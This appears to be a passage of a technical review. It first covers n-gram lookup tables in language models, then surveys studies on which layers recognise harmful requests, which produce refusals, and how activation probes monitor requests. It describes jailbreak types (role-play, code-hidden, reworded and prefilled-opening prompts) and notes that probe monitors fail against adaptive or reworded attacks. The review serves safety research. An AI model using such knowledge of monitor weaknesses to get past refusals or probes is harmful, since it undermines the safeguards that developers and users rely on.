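With one layer fewer, the model with the table scored 0.8 points lower on average, a smaller drop than the 1.4 points the table had added. The shorter model did worse than the baseline on MMLU and PIQA, but the MMLU result is not very informative here because guessing gives 25%.

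The table therefore makes up for at least one layer on these benchmarks, but this doesn't show that it works like a layer. More experts might also make up for a missing layer. Zheng and colleagues did not report results for a 23-layer model without the table, which would show how much removing the layer hurts an ordinary model. Their CKA analysis also found a smaller shift than DeepSeek's, of two or three layers in the middle of the stack.

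None of the five benchmarks requires a long chain of reasoning. The family stories that Curth and colleagues used would be a better test, because the number of relationships to combine is known. If a lookup table adds depth, a model with a table should be able to combine more relationships before answering than an equally large model without one.

### Early, middle and late tables

The depth hypothesis also predicts that a table will work best in the early layers, before the model has used layers for the same job. Cheng and colleagues tested this in a 12-layer model with 3 billion parameters by adding a single table at each layer in turn. Layer 2 (counting from 1) was best, reducing the loss from 1.808 to 1.770. Layer 1 and the deeper layers were worse. Splitting the same table between layers 2 and 6 reduced the loss slightly further, to 1.768.

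They attribute the poor result at layer 1 to the gate, which uses context to evaluate the retrieved vector. No attention has run at that point, so the residual stream contains no information about the context. One round of attention seems to provide enough for the gate to work.

The hypothesis predicts the decline at deeper layers, but almost any useful information would show the same pattern. When a fact is added at layer 10 of 12, only a few layers remain to use it, whether or not it saved the earlier layers any work.

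The Qwen team found no such decline. In their test, every model with a table had the same number of table parameters, and the model without a table was smaller.

| Layer with the table (counting from 1) | Loss | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.585 | 45.4 |
| 1 | 1.541 | 47.3 |
| 2 | 1.541 | 47.9 |
| 4 | 1.544 | 46.9 |
| 10 | 1.544 | 46.6 |
| 15 | 1.543 | 47.4 |
| 25 | 1.541 | 47.4 |

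A table at layer 25 lowered the loss as much as one at layer 2. By layer 25, the model has presumably finished joining the tokens of a name, so a table there can't replace that computation. It probably helps by storing extra information, which the model can use at almost any depth. The benchmark average was highest with the table at layer 2, but only by about half a point over layer 25, which is weak evidence that early placement has an additional benefit.

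Yang and colleagues found a third pattern with their own version of the module. In a 24-layer model, results generally improved as they moved the table from the earliest layers toward the middle, and they chose layer 12 as the best single position. Their module has a separate gate for each component of the retrieved vector, so "bank" can contribute its financial meaning without the riverside one. Such gates might benefit more from the context available in the middle layers. That could explain why their results differ from DeepSeek's, but not why the Qwen team's were flat.

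### What the table supplies

To find out what the model gets from its table, Cheng and colleagues set Engram's output to zero in the trained model. The model's score on TriviaQA fell to 29% of the original, and it kept at most 44% of its score on other tests of factual knowledge. On reading-comprehension tests, which provide a passage containing the answer, it kept 81–93%, with the highest figure on C3, a Chinese reading test.

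Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that turning the table off puts the model in a state it never encountered in training. With the table off, the model's TriviaQA score would be about 15, while the baseline, which never had a table, scored 48.8. An ordinary model can evidently store most of these facts in its layers. A model trained with a table stores them in the table instead and can't recover them without it.

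The same test gave a similar result on a much larger model. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) zeroed the tables in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and accuracy on PopQA fell from 52.4% to 15.6%. The answers were still well formed, but the facts in them were wrong.

A model can collapse this way even if the missing component wasn't retrieving specific content. *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (2026) reports that turning off an Engram module in an image generator ruined the images. But when the tokens used for the lookup were replaced, tokens from an image of the same kind of object worked no better than tokens from an image of a different kind. The generator seemed to rely on the module for general statistics about neighboring parts of images.

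Chen and colleagues' main experiment is better evidence that language models do retrieve specific facts, because it disturbs the model less. They compressed the tables until each stored number took about one bit. The gates hardly changed, so the model still received roughly the same vectors, but with less detail. PopQA accuracy fell by 6.2 points for the least popular quarter of subjects and by 1.5 points for the most popular quarter, as one would expect if the lost detail included facts about rare names.

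The gates follow the same pattern. In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", one gate in the second layer was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three pieces of "Pianoplayers". Across English, Chinese and code, the gates tended to be smaller for more common sequences, though the correlation ranged from almost zero to moderate. The gates also depended on context. For "a good", the sum of the squared gates was 57 times as large in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason".

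Cheng and colleagues showed gates opening at the ends of names such as "Alexander the Great" and of stock phrases such as "By the way". But the model has eight gates at each token, and they displayed the ones that best fit this interpretation. Chen and colleagues' measurements suggest instead that common phrases contribute relatively little and that the table mainly stores information about rare names. An ordinary model may also need the most layers to assemble those names, so the finding doesn't refute the depth hypothesis, but it does make storage a sufficient explanation for much of the benefit.

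### Tables in released models

At least three released models have tables of this kind. The parameter and row counts below come from *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026), and layer numbers start at 1.

| Model | Parameters in tables | Rows read per token | Where the vectors enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 196.6 billion | 48 | Layers 2 and 15 of 40 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 51.2 billion | 16 | Layer 2 of 48 |
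| LongCat-Flash-Lite | 31.4 billion | 12 | Input embeddings |

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes extending the original design's tables to include four-token sequences and dropping the convolution because its benefit didn't justify the added complexity. We can't tell from the new model's scores how much the tables help, because DeepSeek also changed much of the architecture and the training data.

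Lookup tables are appealing partly because the row numbers depend only on the tokens, so a computer can fetch the rows from ordinary memory while the GPU runs the layers below. Cheng and colleagues added a table with 100 billion parameters to a model with 8 billion, and the model ran only 2.8% slower. A table at a later layer leaves more time for fetching. *Placing LLM Lookup Tables by Per-Layer Prefetch Deadlines* (2026) estimates that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 0.27 milliseconds to fetch rows for layer 2 and 14.5 milliseconds for the last layer.

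Engineering also influenced where the companies put their tables. The Qwen team chose layer 2 so that fetching table entries could overlap with the first layer's computation, and DeepSeek chose its two positions to balance memory use during training. The positions in released models are therefore weak evidence about where lookup helps most.

### Adding less, or nothing

Several later designs are attempts to improve on the same idea. *Tensorizing Engram* (2026) found that adding more hash functions to Engram helped only modestly. Sharing components across sequences of different lengths and enlarging those components lowered the loss more consistently.

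*NGM* (Qu, Dong et al., 2026) replaces the learned table with an average of the last few tokens' embeddings. At a few layers of an already trained model, it adds this average to the residual stream if the two point in similar directions. The average score on ten benchmarks rose by 1.0–1.7 points in six Qwen and Llama models. PopQA rose by at most 0.3 points, which makes sense because averaging embeddings adds no new facts. The gains elsewhere suggest that a model can benefit from receiving information about its recent tokens again. That would fit the depth hypothesis if it saved the model some work, but Qu and colleagues did not test this.

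*Think Twice* (2026) describes two models, Logos and Praxis, that had Engram-style tables throughout training but learned to do without them. By the end, the gates had almost closed, at 0.0141 or less, and the tables changed the residual stream by less than 1% of its length. The developers removed the tables before release with almost no loss in performance.

The proposed reason fits the idea that tables and early layers can do the same job. The first two layers of these models contain convolutions that combine each token with up to three before it, so the models had already processed each short sequence before they reached the first table. But Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also has a short convolution in its first layer, and the Qwen team still found tables useful when they added parameters to the model. Size may explain part of the difference, because the tables in Logos had 1.8 billion parameters,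 compared with 51 billion in Qwen's, and so had much less room for the rare names that seem to benefit most.

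## Where models recognise a harmful request and where they refuse it

A lookup table like Engram could learn that "pipe bomb" is a dangerous phrase. But it reads only a few tokens at a time, so it couldn't distinguish a request for instructions from a question about how the police make one safe. To do that, a model has to use the whole request. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests as part of alignment training, and people use prompts called jailbreaks to get around the refusals. If recognition and refusal each happened at a known depth, developers would know which layers to monitor and which to protect. Researchers have proposed depths ranging from the first few layers to the last quarter of the model.

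### Early or middle

In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024), Zhou, Yu and colleagues trained weak classifiers, a kind of simple probe, on the activations of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The classifiers could already distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones in the early layers. Zhou and colleagues concluded that models learn this distinction before alignment training. In their account, alignment links the distinction to words with a negative tone in the middle layers, and later layers turn these into a refusal.

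*Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, also linked the handling of harmful requests to the early layers. The neurons that were consistently important for this task made up less than 1% of the parameters and were mostly in the attention parts of "the first several layers".

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, from the same conference, instead found a short run of "safety layers" in the middle. The researchers compared the vectors for harmful and ordinary requests at each layer, then refined the boundaries by scaling the weights of groups of layers and counting refusals. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new training data look harmless, so they also tried freezing the safety layers and fine-tuning only the rest. The models kept much more of their safety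 than after ordinary fine-tuning and did about as well on the new task. Changes to the safety layers therefore seem to be an important way that fine-tuning weakens refusals. The experiment can't show whether these layers recognize harm, produce refusals or do both, because freezing them would protect either function.

The clearest evidence against an early location comes from Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tripwire*. They gave models 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts and ranked neurons by how well each separated the two groups at the last token. They excluded neurons that also responded strongly to ordinary exam questions. The top 2,500 included almost none from the early layers. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have 32 layers, the count peaked at layers 12–16, and in the 28-layer Qwen2.5 7B most of the neurons were in layers 15–21. (They don't state whether they count from 0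 or 1.)

| Study | Models | Measure | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* | Several families, 7 to 70 billion parameters | Weak classifiers on activations | Early |
| *Safety-Specific Neuron* | Models including Llama 3 8B | Neurons important for handling harmful requests | First several layers |
| *Safety Layers* | Aligned models including Llama 3 8B | Differences between vectors, and refusals after scaling weights | Middle |
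| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | MLP neurons that best separate harmful from harmless prompts | Middle |

The two neuron studies conflict less than they seem to. Zhao and colleagues examined only MLP neurons, so they could not find the attention neurons that make up most of the other study's set. Their ranking also favors the layers with the strongest signal. They note that activations for harmful and harmless prompts differ statistically on almost every neuron in the model, so the early layers do contain information about harm, even though the 2,500 neurons that best separate the prompts are in other layers.

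Zhao and colleagues selected 2,500 neurons for their role in recognizing harm, but these neurons also affect refusal. When the researchers held all of them at their average values for harmful prompts, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 0.3% of jailbreak prompts, down from 33.1%, but it also refused 31.3% of harmless requests. A strong enough signal in these middle-layer neurons evidently makes the model refuse regardless of the request's content.

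### Measuring recognition and refusal separately

The studies might not conflict if some located recognition and others located refusal. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, measured both in the same models. They studied 18 pairs of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of a base model and its version after alignment and other post-training. They counted layers from 0.

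For recognition, they trained probes on what each attention part and each MLP adds to the residual stream. They also measured whether harmful and harmless prompts became easier to separate after each addition. For refusal, they used a version of the logit lens. Let R be the total probability that it gives to tokens typical of a refusal, and C the total for tokens typical of a helpful answer. The amount of refusal that a component writes is

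refusal written = log(R/C) after the component − log(R/C) before it

If an MLP raises R from 10% to 60% and lowers C from 40% to 20%, its contribution is log 3 − log 0.25, or about 2.5. Weng and colleagues then subtracted the average contribution for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, so a component that favors refusal equally for every prompt scores zero.

In all 36 models, harmful requests were easier to detect from attention outputs than from MLP outputs, with the largest difference in the early layers. Attention also contributed most to separating harmful from harmless prompts, mainly in early layers, while the MLPs contributed almost nothing or made separation slightly worse. In all 18 aligned models, however, the MLPs contributed more to refusal than attention did, and their largest contributions came near the final layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the MLPs' contributions to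 refusal totalled 12.3, and attention's totalled about zero.

The finding about attention is partly a consequence of how transformers work. Weng and colleagues measured the aligned models at the end of the chat template, where the token is the same for every request. Any information about the request has to reach that position through attention, since an MLP can't read other positions. MLPs at the words of the request could recognize the harm, and attention could merely copy the result to the last token. The experiment shows that information about harm reaches the last token early, but it doesn't show that attention computes that information.

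The refusal measure has a different bias, because the logit lens is least reliable in the lower layers. If a middle layer determined that the model would refuse and the last few layers converted this into words, the measure would attribute the refusal mostly to the last few layers.

### What alignment training changes

Harm was about as readable in the base models as in the aligned ones, which supports Zhou and colleagues' claim that models learn to distinguish harmful from harmless requests before alignment. But the MLPs wrote more refusal in the aligned model than in the base model in all 18 pairs. The median share of their positive contributions that came from the last quarter of the layers also rose, from 23% to 64%.

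That shift toward late layers is less reliable than the overall increase. In the main comparison, only the aligned models received prompts in a chat template. When Weng and colleagues gave both versions of six models the same plain text, the MLPs still contributed more to refusal after alignment in all six, but the share from the last quarter of layers rose in only two. In Llama 3.1 8B, that share fell from 25% to 23%, and the layer that contributed most moved earlier, from 74% to 58% of the model's depth.

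### Testing the link between attention and MLPs

Weng and colleagues also tested whether the MLPs pass on the signal from attention. They paired harmful and harmless requests and copied attention outputs from the harmful run into the harmless one. Then they repeated the patch while restoring some later MLP outputs to their values from the unaltered run. If refusal depends on those MLPs, restoring them should cancel the patch's effect. The table shows how many of 100 harmless requests each model refused.

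| Model | Unaltered | Attention patched | Attention patched, MLPs restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3 8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |

In three of the four models, the patch caused extra refusals, and restoring the MLPs removed most of them. In a further test on separate prompts, restoring the MLPs removed 27–83% of the patch's effect on the refusal score. Restoring attention at the same layers removed at most 19%, and in two models it made the effect larger. The choice of MLPs mattered less in some models than in others. In Gemma, a random set of later MLPs blocked 74% of the effect of the harmful-to-harmless patch, compared with 82% for the chosen set.

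These results are good evidence that later MLPs turn a signal from attention into a refusal, but those attention layers weren't early ones. The researchers patched the layers where their probes worked best, which were 11–13 of 32 in Llama, 18–21 of 36 in Qwen3 8B and 25–28 of 48 in Gemma. When they patched one attention layer at a time in a larger set of models, the effect on refusal became clearer in the middle and later layers. So early attention makes harm readable at the last token, but the study doesn't show that refusal depends on that early signal.

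### A narrow range for refusal

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, located refusal by removing weights rather than by using the logit lens. They started with a set of weights, spread over the whole model, whose removal disables refusal. Then they looked for the shortest run of consecutive layers where removing only the weights from that set had nearly the same effect. They did the same for the ability to write harmful answers, using a different set of weights. They counted a behavior as localized if the run covered no more than a quarter of the model. Layer numbers start from 0.

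| Model | Total layers | Refusal | Writing harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 11–15 | 2–17 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 24–29 | None found within half the model |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64 | 40–46 | None found within half the model |

In each model, refusal depended on a run of five to seven layers. The run lies at 34–50% of depth in Llama, 50–63% in the smaller Qwen and 63–73% in the larger one. These ranges are well after the early layers but before the last quarter, where Weng and colleagues found that layers wrote the most refusal. The two results are compatible if the middle layers determine whether the model refuses and later MLPs raise the scores of the corresponding tokens. Weng and colleagues' data offer some support for this, because in Llama 3.1 8B the first sustained run of MLPs that wrote refusal was layers 14–18, immediately after the best layers for recognition.

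The ability to write harmful answers could not be localized in any of the three models, but it depends on only about 0.0005–0.001% of the weights, or roughly 40,000–80,000 in Llama 3.1 8B. To find them, Orgad and colleagues estimated how much each weight helped the model produce harmful answers and excluded those that also mattered for ordinary instructions. Removing the weights they identified made the models far less able to give harmful answers, even when refusal had been disabled. Removing weights chosen using one kind of harm, such as malware, also reduced other kinds, such as hate speech.

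In Llama, most of these weights' effect came from the lower half of the layers. With refusal disabled, harmful answers scored 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing all the chosen weights reduced the score to 0.35, removing only those in layers 0–15 reduced it to 0.41, and removing only those in layers 16–31 left it at 0.67. The researchers also tried removing the weights from runs of eight layers, which never brought the score below 0.61. They conclude that the mechanism is spread over many layers. But the remaining weights might also make up for a few missing ones, as Pythia's layers seem to, and then every short run would look unimportant.

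### Recognition without a location of its own

Orgad and colleagues also tested whether models that had lost the ability to write harmful answers could still recognize harmful requests. When asked whether a request was harmful, the altered Llama 3.1 8B still answered yes for essentially all the harmful ones. But its judgment was clearly worse, as it also answered yes for 32% of harmless requests, up from 2%.

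They then tried to remove recognition itself. In Llama they couldn't remove it separately, because accuracy at detecting harm, accuracy on trivia questions and the coherence of the answers all declined together. In Qwen2.5 14B they found weights whose removal stopped the model from identifying harmful requests but left most other abilities intact.

The Qwen result doesn't establish that the model lost the ability to recognize harm. After the change, it answered "no" for almost every request, harmful or harmless, so it may only have lost the tendency to answer "yes" to this kind of question. It also still refused 81% of harmful requests, which is hard to explain if it no longer had any information about which ones were harmful.

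The Llama result makes sense if recognizing harm is largely ordinary reading comprehension. A model has to understand a request before it can judge whether the request is dangerous, and it uses the same layers to understand a trivia question. In that case, there may be no compact set of recognition layers, even though probes can read the outcome in most layers.

### Requests that a model recognizes but answers

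If recognition and refusal are separate, a model should sometimes recognise a harmful request and answer it anyway. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) found many such cases in FlexiDepth, a version of Llama 3 8B that saves computation by skipping some layers for some tokens. FlexiDepth always runs the first 16 of its 32 layers and can skip only the last 16.

FlexiDepth gave harmful answers to 41.7% of the prompts in one set of jailbreaks, compared with 8.3% for the original model. Yet a probe at layer 16, before the model skips any layers, separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.946. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 led to harmful answers even though a probe at layer 20 had classified them as harmful.

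Li and Harris then skipped or restored a single later layer while the model read the prompt. Skipping a layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in six cases, and restoring one turned a harmful answer into a refusal in one case. In another 170 cases, the model kept refusing. Later layers can therefore change the outcome after harm is readable, but refusal rarely depends on any one of them.

It also matters when the skipped layers run. Restoring them only while the model read the prompt reduced harmful answers from 41.7% to 9.6%, while restoring them only while it wrote the answer reduced them to 36.4%. Processing before the first output token seems to largely determine whether the model refuses. Part of the improvement came from more refusals overall, though, as refusals of harmless requests rose from 12.0% to 27.6%. With the layers restored throughout, the model gave harmful answers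 7.6% of the time and refused 7.2% of harmless requests.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, tracked recognition and refusal across layers as two directions. Each direction is the difference between the average activations on 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. They call the difference at the last token of the request the harmfulness direction, and the difference at the chat-template token after it the refusal direction. The names come from earlier studies, which found that altering the direction at the later token changes whether a model refuses. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions were most similar around layer 12 and least similar in layers 20–28 (apparently counting from 0).

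In the later layers, a prompt can activate one direction without the other, and jailbreaks differ in which they affect. At layer 27, prompts that ask the model to play an unrestricted character activated the harmfulness direction but not the refusal direction. Prompts that hide a request inside computer code activated neither. Prompts that reword the request do not fit the account well. They activated the refusal direction but not the harmfulness direction, and the model still answered, so an active refusal direction evidently isn't always enough to cause a refusal.

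Recognition can also come at a later point in the text rather than in a later layer. Chua and colleagues found that once the model had started writing a harmful answer, signs of harm reappeared, strongly for the character and rewording prompts and moderately for the code prompts.

To link recognition more closely to refusal, Chua and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to activate both directions together on harmful prompts and neither on harmless ones, mainly in layers 25–28. The average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak fell from 43.0% to 9.2%, and wrongful refusals on a test of harmless requests fell from 10.9% to 3.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same prompts reduced the jailbreak success rate to 15.7% but raised wrongful refusals to 23.9%. The new training helped least against requests hidden in code, whose success rate fell from 35% to 29%. Chua and colleagues attribute this to there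 being no initial signal for the training to strengthen.

Weng and colleagues studied when signs of harm recognition and refusal appear in six Qwen models that write out their reasoning before answering. Harm stayed readable throughout the reasoning, though less clearly in the middle. The MLPs added little refusal signal during the reasoning and then a large amount just before the first token of the answer. The refusal may still have been determined earlier, because the measure tracks which token is likely to come next, and a token such as "Sorry" is unlikely in the middle of reasoning even if the model is already going to refuse.

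### Seven measurements in one model

Several of these studies used Llama 3.1 8B, so their results can be compared directly. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) also used this model in *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*. They scaled each layer's output up and down and counted how often the model still responded safely to 36,000 harmful requests in 18 languages. Layer 8 mattered most across languages. The model has 32 layers, numbered from 0 in all of these studies except possibly that of Zhao and colleagues.

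| What the researchers measured | Layers | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling the layer changes the number of safe responses most | 8 | Li and colleagues |
| Attention outputs reveal harm best | 11–13 | Weng and colleagues |
| Harmfulness and refusal directions are most similar | About 12 | Chua and colleagues |
| Removing weights disables refusal | 11–15 | Orgad and colleagues |
| MLP neurons that best separate harmful from harmless prompts are most common | 12–16 | Zhao and colleagues |
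| MLPs first write refusal over several layers in a row | 14–18 | Weng and colleagues |
| A single MLP writes the most refusal | Usually 31 | Weng and colleagues |

Five of the seven measurements fall between layers 11 and 18, although they rely on quite different methods. This suggests that recognition and refusal meet slightly below the middle of this model. The evidence is weaker than five independent results would be, because the studies used overlapping sets of prompts and probes usually find the meaning of a whole sentence most easily in the middle layers. The depth also varies between models. In Qwen2.5 32B, refusal depended on layers almost two-thirds of the way up.

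Separating recognition from refusal therefore resolves much of the original conflict, but models don't simply recognise harm early and refuse late. Zhou and colleagues' classifiers show that information about harm is available in the early layers. *Safety Layers* and *Tripwire* point to the middle layers, where that information is strongest and refusal depends on it. The last layers mainly raise the scores of the tokens that express the refusal.

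The *Safety-Specific Neuron* study is harder to interpret because it chose neurons for their importance, not for what a probe could read from them. Early attention could be essential for refusal without recognising harm. For instance, without the early heads that help join word pieces, a model would have little chance of recognising "ricin" in a request about poison. The same argument applies to the scaling experiment, where layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B was among the most important layers for English, Arabic and Hindi, because scaling a layer that early disturbs the input to every later layer.

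### Words, topics and intent

A probe that separates harmful from harmless requests at layer 3 may be detecting little more than alarming words. To see what different layers respond to, Li and colleagues ran harmful requests through Llama 3.1 8B and examined the labels of the sparse features that activated at four depths.

| Layer (of 32, counting from 0) | Kind of information | Examples of feature labels |
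|---|---|---|
| 3 | Individual words and local meaning | Spoofing, lying, spying |
| 7 | Concrete harmful scenarios | Hoaxes, crimes, making bombs or guns |
| 11 | Harmful intent and deception | Fraud, illicit requests, hiding evidence |
| 15 | Broad violations of safety policy | Illegal activities, abuse and hate, evasion |

The progression from words to scenarios to intent is consistent with early layers processing short phrases and later ones adding context. But the table contains selected examples, and its rows are not clearly distinct. For example, "lying" at layer 3 could describe intent as easily as "fraud" at layer 11. Li and colleagues also did not intervene on any of these features, so the labels remain guesses.

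Requests that use the same alarming words for different purposes would provide stronger evidence that early signals depend on wording. Questions about killing a frozen computer program and killing a neighbor share a verb, so a layer that responds only to the verb should respond to both in the same way. Weng and colleagues matched their harmful and harmless prompts in form, so a probe can't rely on sentence structure but can still rely on the words that differ.

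Even in the middle layers, recognition of harm seems to depend on a request's wording as well as its purpose. Weng and colleagues found that, among harmless requests that sound dangerous, those that models wrongly refused had higher recognition scores than those they answered, though still lower than openly harmful requests. Harmful requests disguised by one kind of rewriting had unusually low scores, and models often answered them. Most of these scores came from layers at least a third of the way up the model, so surface wording still matters well beyond the early layers.

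Li and Harris describe one case in which a request's purpose seems to have mattered by the middle of the model. They used two requests for a tutorial on weaknesses in login systems, one to help developers repair them and one to help attackers exploit them. At layer 16 of 32 (counting from 1), they replaced the vector at the last token of the developers' request with the one from the attackers' request. The model began its answer with "I am not capable of providing tutorials" and then explained how developers could repair the weaknesses. A random vector of the same length did not have this effect. Both requests had the same topic, so the transferred vector must have carried something else about the attackers' request that made a refusal more likely. This might have been the request's purpose, or only the presence of words such as "attackers" and "exploit".

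Translating a request changes its words but keeps its purpose, so comparing languages is another way to separate words from meaning. In Li and colleagues' scaling experiment, layer 8 of Llama 3.1 8B was important in many languages, but the next most important layers were 12 and 14 for Japanese and Korean and 18 and 19 for Dutch. If safe responses depended only on a shared representation of intent, the same layers should matter in every language.

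The differences also mattered in practice. Li and colleagues used activations to find training examples that would weaken a model's safety. They compared a filter that uses one layer with one that also uses layers chosen for each language. Three of the four models gave fewer harmful responses after fine-tuning on data filtered with the multi-layer method. For the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, the two filters did almost equally well.

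## Monitoring a model from its early layers

Refusal training fails often enough that some companies also run monitors to detect harmful requests while a model is in use. One kind, a probe on the model's own activations, takes little compute. An early layer seems like a good place for the probe because the model could stop before doing most of its computation.

Moving a probe from the top layer to an early one saves little computation when the monitor blocks few requests. Suppose a request and its answer have 1,000 tokens each, and every token takes the same amount of computation. If a probe at the top layer blocks the request, the model never writes the answer, which saves half the computation. A probe at 20% of depth would also save 80% of the work on the request, for a total saving of 90%. But the extra saving applies only to blocked requests, because the model needs its remaining layers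 to answer the others. If the monitor blocks one request in 1,000, moving the probe saves about 0.04% of all computation.

Stopping a model before its last layer saves more computation when the model is used only as a monitor. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes a monitor that classifies the record of an AI agent's actions without writing any text. Probes on Qwen3 4B, which has 36 layers, became more accurate through the early layers and did best at layer 22. Developers could therefore delete the 14 layers above it and save about 39% of the computation. Cutting the model at an earlier layer would save more but make the monitor less accurate.

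### How a probe monitor works

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. Li and Harris found that recognizing harm and producing a refusal involve different computations, so a monitor of this kind doesn't need to read the layers that produce the refusal.

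The researchers ran labeled requests through Gemini 2.5 Flash and saved the vector at every token from one layer in the middle of the model. The simplest probe learns a vector w and scores a request of n tokens by averaging:

score = (w · x_1 + w · x_2 + ... + w · x_n) / n

where x_j is the saved vector at token j. If the score is above a threshold, the monitor intervenes. Gemini has to compute these vectors anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost at any layer.

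Averaging scores across tokens works badly on long inputs. If 20 tokens that reveal an attack score 10 each and the other 9,980 score −1, the average is about −0.98. One of the team's designs, MultiMax, computes several scores at each token, finds the highest value of each score across the input, and adds those values up. Another takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. Training on long inputs gave similar results but cost over ten times as much.

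The team set the threshold on separate data and gave the most weight to false alarms, which are hard to avoid because attackers and defenders ask similar questions about security. The best probes performed about as well as a monitor that prompts Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify each request, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending Flash the 8% of requests with the least certain probe scores gave a lower error than either monitor alone, though the margin of uncertainty was wide. The probes did little to stop attackers who adapt their prompts to the monitor.

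To choose a layer, developers usually train a probe at each one and keep the one that does best on held-out examples. This tends to favor the middle or later layers. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), for example, reads activations from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B at about two-thirds of their depth, where a linear probe best separates malicious from harmless inputs. But held-out examples often come from the same sources as the training examples. If the wording predicts the label in both, a probe can score nearly perfectly even at a layer that contains little except wording.

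### A withdrawn result about the first layers

In June 2026, Mitra reported what looked like a clear example of this problem in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*. In November, Mitra added a note that errors in the evaluation code leave the study's experimental results unsupported, so the figures below are only a record of the original claim.

Mitra's probes read the first few tokens of a model's answer. They were meant to catch attacks in which the user supplies the answer's opening words, so that the model seems to have agreed already. Across seven models with 7 to 31 billion parameters, the reported AUROC was 0.97–1.00 on data similar to the training data. The probes for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 31B worked best at layer 1, just past the embeddings, as did a retrained probe for Mistral 7B.

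When the openings used new wording, the layer 1 probe for Llama reportedly detected none of the harmful answers. A probe at layer 17 of Gemma 2 9B detected all of them, and one at layer 4 of Gemma 3 12B detected 75%. In Mistral 7B, moving the probe from layer 1 to layer 11 reportedly raised the detection rate from 64% to 91%.

This evidence would have been weak even without the errors, because the figure for each model came from at most five openings, and Qwen3 and Gemma 4 gave no harmful answers for the probes to catch. The probe at layer 4 of Qwen2.5 7B caught only 25%, which didn't fit the pattern.

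Mitra's explanation is still plausible. After one layer, the vector at a token mostly reflects that token and some of its context. If the attacks in the training data all begin with words such as "Sure", a probe can score perfectly by detecting those words, but it will fail when an attacker writes "Delighted" instead. A deeper layer also contains information about meaning, but if wording and meaning always agree in the training data, training won't favor a probe that uses meaning over one that uses wording. A deeper layer therefore makes it possible for a probe to generalize, but doesn't ensure it.

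### Topics and harm

A classifier can do well on some common test data using wording alone. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, trained two classifiers that used only the words or letter sequences in a request. Their AUROCs were 0.976 and 0.987 on a broad collection of harmful and harmless requests, but fell to 0.535 and 0.567, close to chance, on pairs of requests with the same topic and a similar form. A probe in the first few layers has access to the same words, so a high score on the broad collection would be weak evidence that the probe detects harm.

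Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) make the most direct comparison of an early and a middle layer in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* They trained probes on layers 8 and 16 of Vicuna 7B, a 32-layer chat model from 2023, and set each probe's threshold to block about 1% of a set of ordinary instructions.

| Test | Layer 8 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for harmful and harmless prompts | 0.643 | 0.933 |
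| AUROC for two collections of harmless prompts | 0.866 | 0.792 |
| Harmful prompts blocked | 21% | 89% |
| Harmless prompts from the same benchmark blocked | 7% | 26% |
| Harmful prompts blocked after attackers adapted them | 0% | 0% |

The early probe was better at telling two harmless collections apart than at detecting harm, and Alotaibi and Ahmed call it "substantially a topic detector". The benchmark matches its harmful prompts with harmless counterparts, so knowing the topic doesn't help much. The middle probe also responded to the source of the text, but it detected harm much better. This is good evidence against relying on layer 8 in this model. Similar tests at more layers and in newer models are needed to find where early probes generally become useful.

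A layer sweep published in August 2026 points weakly in the same direction. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, used 16 pairs of prompts, such as one about building an explosive device and one about building a birdhouse. At each layer, Messenger found the direction between the average harmful and average harmless vectors and measured

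separation = (harmful average − harmless average) / standard deviation

along that direction. In an unmodified Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, separation was lowest at layer 8, the shallowest one tested (20% of depth). It was 3.21 there, compared with 4.66 at the layer that Messenger's method selected.

The difference may be due to chance. With only 16 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the higher figure runs from 2.91 to 7.21. A separation of 3.21 is already large, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.99 if the scores are normally distributed. Messenger acknowledges that the method overstates separation because it uses the same pairs to choose the direction and measure the separation. The explosive and the birdhouse are also easy to tell apart from a few words, so the result at layer 8 doesn't show that an early layer can recognize harm.

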